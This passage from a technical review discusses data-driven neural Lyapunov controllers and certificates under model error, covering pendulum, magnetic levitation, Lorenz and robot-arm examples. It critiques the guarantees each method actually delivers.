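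### When the form of the equations is known

The bound becomes much easier if the engineer knows which terms the equations contain. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, assume that

f(x, u) = AZ(x, u),

where Z is a known list of functions and A an unknown matrix of coefficients. For a pendulum, the list contains the tilt, its sine, the velocity and the torque. Each sample records the state, the input and the rate of change of the state. If the samples are exact and varied enough, a linear calculation recovers A exactly. The model error is then zero, and a certificate for the fitted model is also one for the plant.

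Samples that do not fit show that the list is incomplete, but even a perfect fit to every sample cannot prove that it is complete. Friction, for example, might change abruptly at a speed that nobody recorded.

After identifying A, Hu and colleagues train a controller and V together, search for counterexamples, and use the solver dReal to check the Lyapunov conditions. dReal skips a small ball around the origin, so they prove stability there with a quadratic Lyapunov function from the linearised closed loop. The table uses coordinates scaled so that the box under study runs from −1 to 1.

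| Plant | Samples | Radius skipped by dReal | Radius covered by the quadratic function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system with an input | 300 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Magnetic levitation | 50 | 0.04 | 0.062 |
| Pendulum with noisy data | 50 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The magnet holds an iron ball at a gap of 7 mm, and the box allows deviations of 1.5 mm. A final tanh layer keeps the voltage within 2 volts of its resting value.

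The Lorenz example is a weak test of the method because the problem is easy to solve by hand. The system is x₁' = a(x₂ − x₁), x₂' = rx₁ − x₂ − x₁x₃ + u, x₃' = x₁x₂ − cx₃. Under u = −(a + r)x₁, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate −ax₁² − x₂² − cx₃², which proves convergence from every state. The network's certificate covers at most the box where each coordinate lies between −1 and 1.

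The last column of the table depends on the curvature of the closed-loop dynamics near the origin. Hu and colleagues estimate this curvature by taking the largest value at densely sampled states, which does not prove an upper bound. They also sample only inside the skipped ball, although the bound must hold on a whole ellipse containing that ball. In the levitation example, the conclusion would fail if the true maximum were about 1.5 times the sampled one. Interval arithmetic could supply a rigorous bound.

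For the noisy pendulum, each measured rate of change is wrong by up to 0.01, so the certificate must hold for every matrix A consistent with the data and the noise bound. All four functions in the list are zero at the origin, so the model error caused by an error in A shrinks as the state approaches the origin. This gives the slope bound that a plain ε lacks, so the method can aim for convergence to the origin itself.

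The noise bound is another assumption, and extra samples do not remove its effect, because an error that always pushes in the direction of the tilt looks the same as stronger gravity, however long the recording. Independent random errors would average out, but the resulting guarantee would hold only with some probability. Hu and colleagues certified the pendulum with up to 1,000 samples, but report that certification became harder with more data. They attribute the difficulty to their bound on the total noise, which grows with the number of samples. However, a direct calculation shows that the sensitivity of A to that noise falls at the same rate if the samples are evenly spread, so the difficulty should stay roughly constant.

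### Model error as a disturbance

Another approach accepts that the state may only come close to the origin. A closed loop with a disturbance d is input-to-state stable if

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + ρ(D),

where D is the largest size of the disturbance and ρ(D) goes to zero with D. The matching kind of CLF, an ISS-CLF, is a function V that some input can make fall whenever |x| ≥ ρ(D). Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties*, treat the difference between plant and model as such a disturbance. If V falls at the rate κ|x|² under the model and its gradient is at most M, then at least half of that rate remains wherever |x|² ≥ 2MD/κ. (Errors in the state measurements that reach the running controller are a separate matter, which Ledyaev and Sontag's theorem covers.)

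The program starts from a wrong model and corrects it during training. For the pendulum, the initial model has a mass of 0.8 kg and a length of 0.4 m, while the true values are 1 kg and 0.5 m. The program fits the measured rate of change of V, written V', instead of the full motion of the state. This makes sense because a model error that points along a level set of V has no effect on V'.

The estimated region of attraction for the pendulum filled 37.4% of the state space, compared with 9.6% for an LQR function. For a cart-pole it filled 1.2%, compared with 0.4%. Wei and colleagues also show that an earlier method, which ignores model error, produced a region from which four plotted paths diverged when it was given the wrong pendulum model.

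dReal could handle only a version of the pendulum with smaller networks. It found no counterexample in a region filling about 34.6% of the state space, excluding a ball of radius 0.3. That proof covers the fitted model, and extending it to the plant requires a numerical value for D, which Wei and colleagues do not derive. They argue that D is finite because the functions involved are continuous, but this does not show how large D is.

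### A Lyapunov function as a shield

A learned V can also correct a controller while it runs. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) starts from Slotine and Li's adaptive controller, a standard method for robot arms that adjusts its estimates of masses and other constants during the motion. A policy trained by reinforcement learning adds a torque correction, and a shield based on V checks the total torque.

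As in Sontag's universal formula, V changes at the rate a + b·τ under a torque τ. The shield requires V to fall at least at the rate λV, with an extra margin Mε for model error. It computes the excess

c = a + b·τ + λV + Mε

and, if c is positive, replaces τ with τ − cb/|b|². This is the smallest change that satisfies the condition, and it needs no optimisation program.

The formula breaks down at the target. There a, b and V are all zero, so c equals Mε whatever the torque. Nearby, the correction can become enormous. For the plant x' = u with V = x² and a proposed input of zero, the shield applies

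u = −λx/2 − Mε/(2x),

which grows without limit as x goes to zero. Replacing M with the actual gradient 2|x| changes the second term to −ε for positive x and +ε for negative x. This input stays bounded and overpowers any model error of size up to ε, but it jumps at the origin and may chatter. (This example is a direct calculation.)

The stability theorem has a further problem when the arm follows a moving target. V depends on the joint angles as well as the tracking errors, and it is zero only if all of them are zero. If V decayed exponentially, the angles would therefore go to zero, and the arm could not follow the swinging reference motion used in the experiments.

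On a simulated two-joint arm carrying 0.4 kg, the shield without a margin reduced the tracking error from 0.417 to 0.247 radians. With a margin of 0.5, the error was 0.443, worse than without learning. Even that margin may be too small. Cirrincione and Fagiolini estimate that M could be as large as 600, in which case a margin of 0.5 would cover a model error of only 0.0008.

With normal friction, the learned controller also beat the original at only one of the eight payloads tested, 0.4 kg. With no payload, its error reached 22 radians, compared with 0.5 for the original. Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace this failure to states where b is nearly zero, because the correction divides by |b|².

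Their ε has to bound the largest model error, but training measures only the average error. They also give a statistical bound on violations of the Lyapunov condition, whose error term shrinks like N^(−1/(d+2)) for N samples and d state variables. For the small arm, which has ten variables, halving that term takes 4,096 times as many samples. They call the bound vacuous above ten variables, and their larger test, a seven-joint Franka Panda arm, has 35. On that arm, the controller's tracking error was 1.7% larger than that of a controller with the exact equations.

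None of the four groups tested a controller on hardware, and even the Panda arm was simulated. Zhou and colleagues list noisy measurements and real machines as future work. In a simulation, the designer can compare the fitted model with the true equations at any state, but on a real machine the bound on the model error has to come from physical knowledge, such as a limit on how sharply friction can change. If that limit is wrong, the certificate may not hold.
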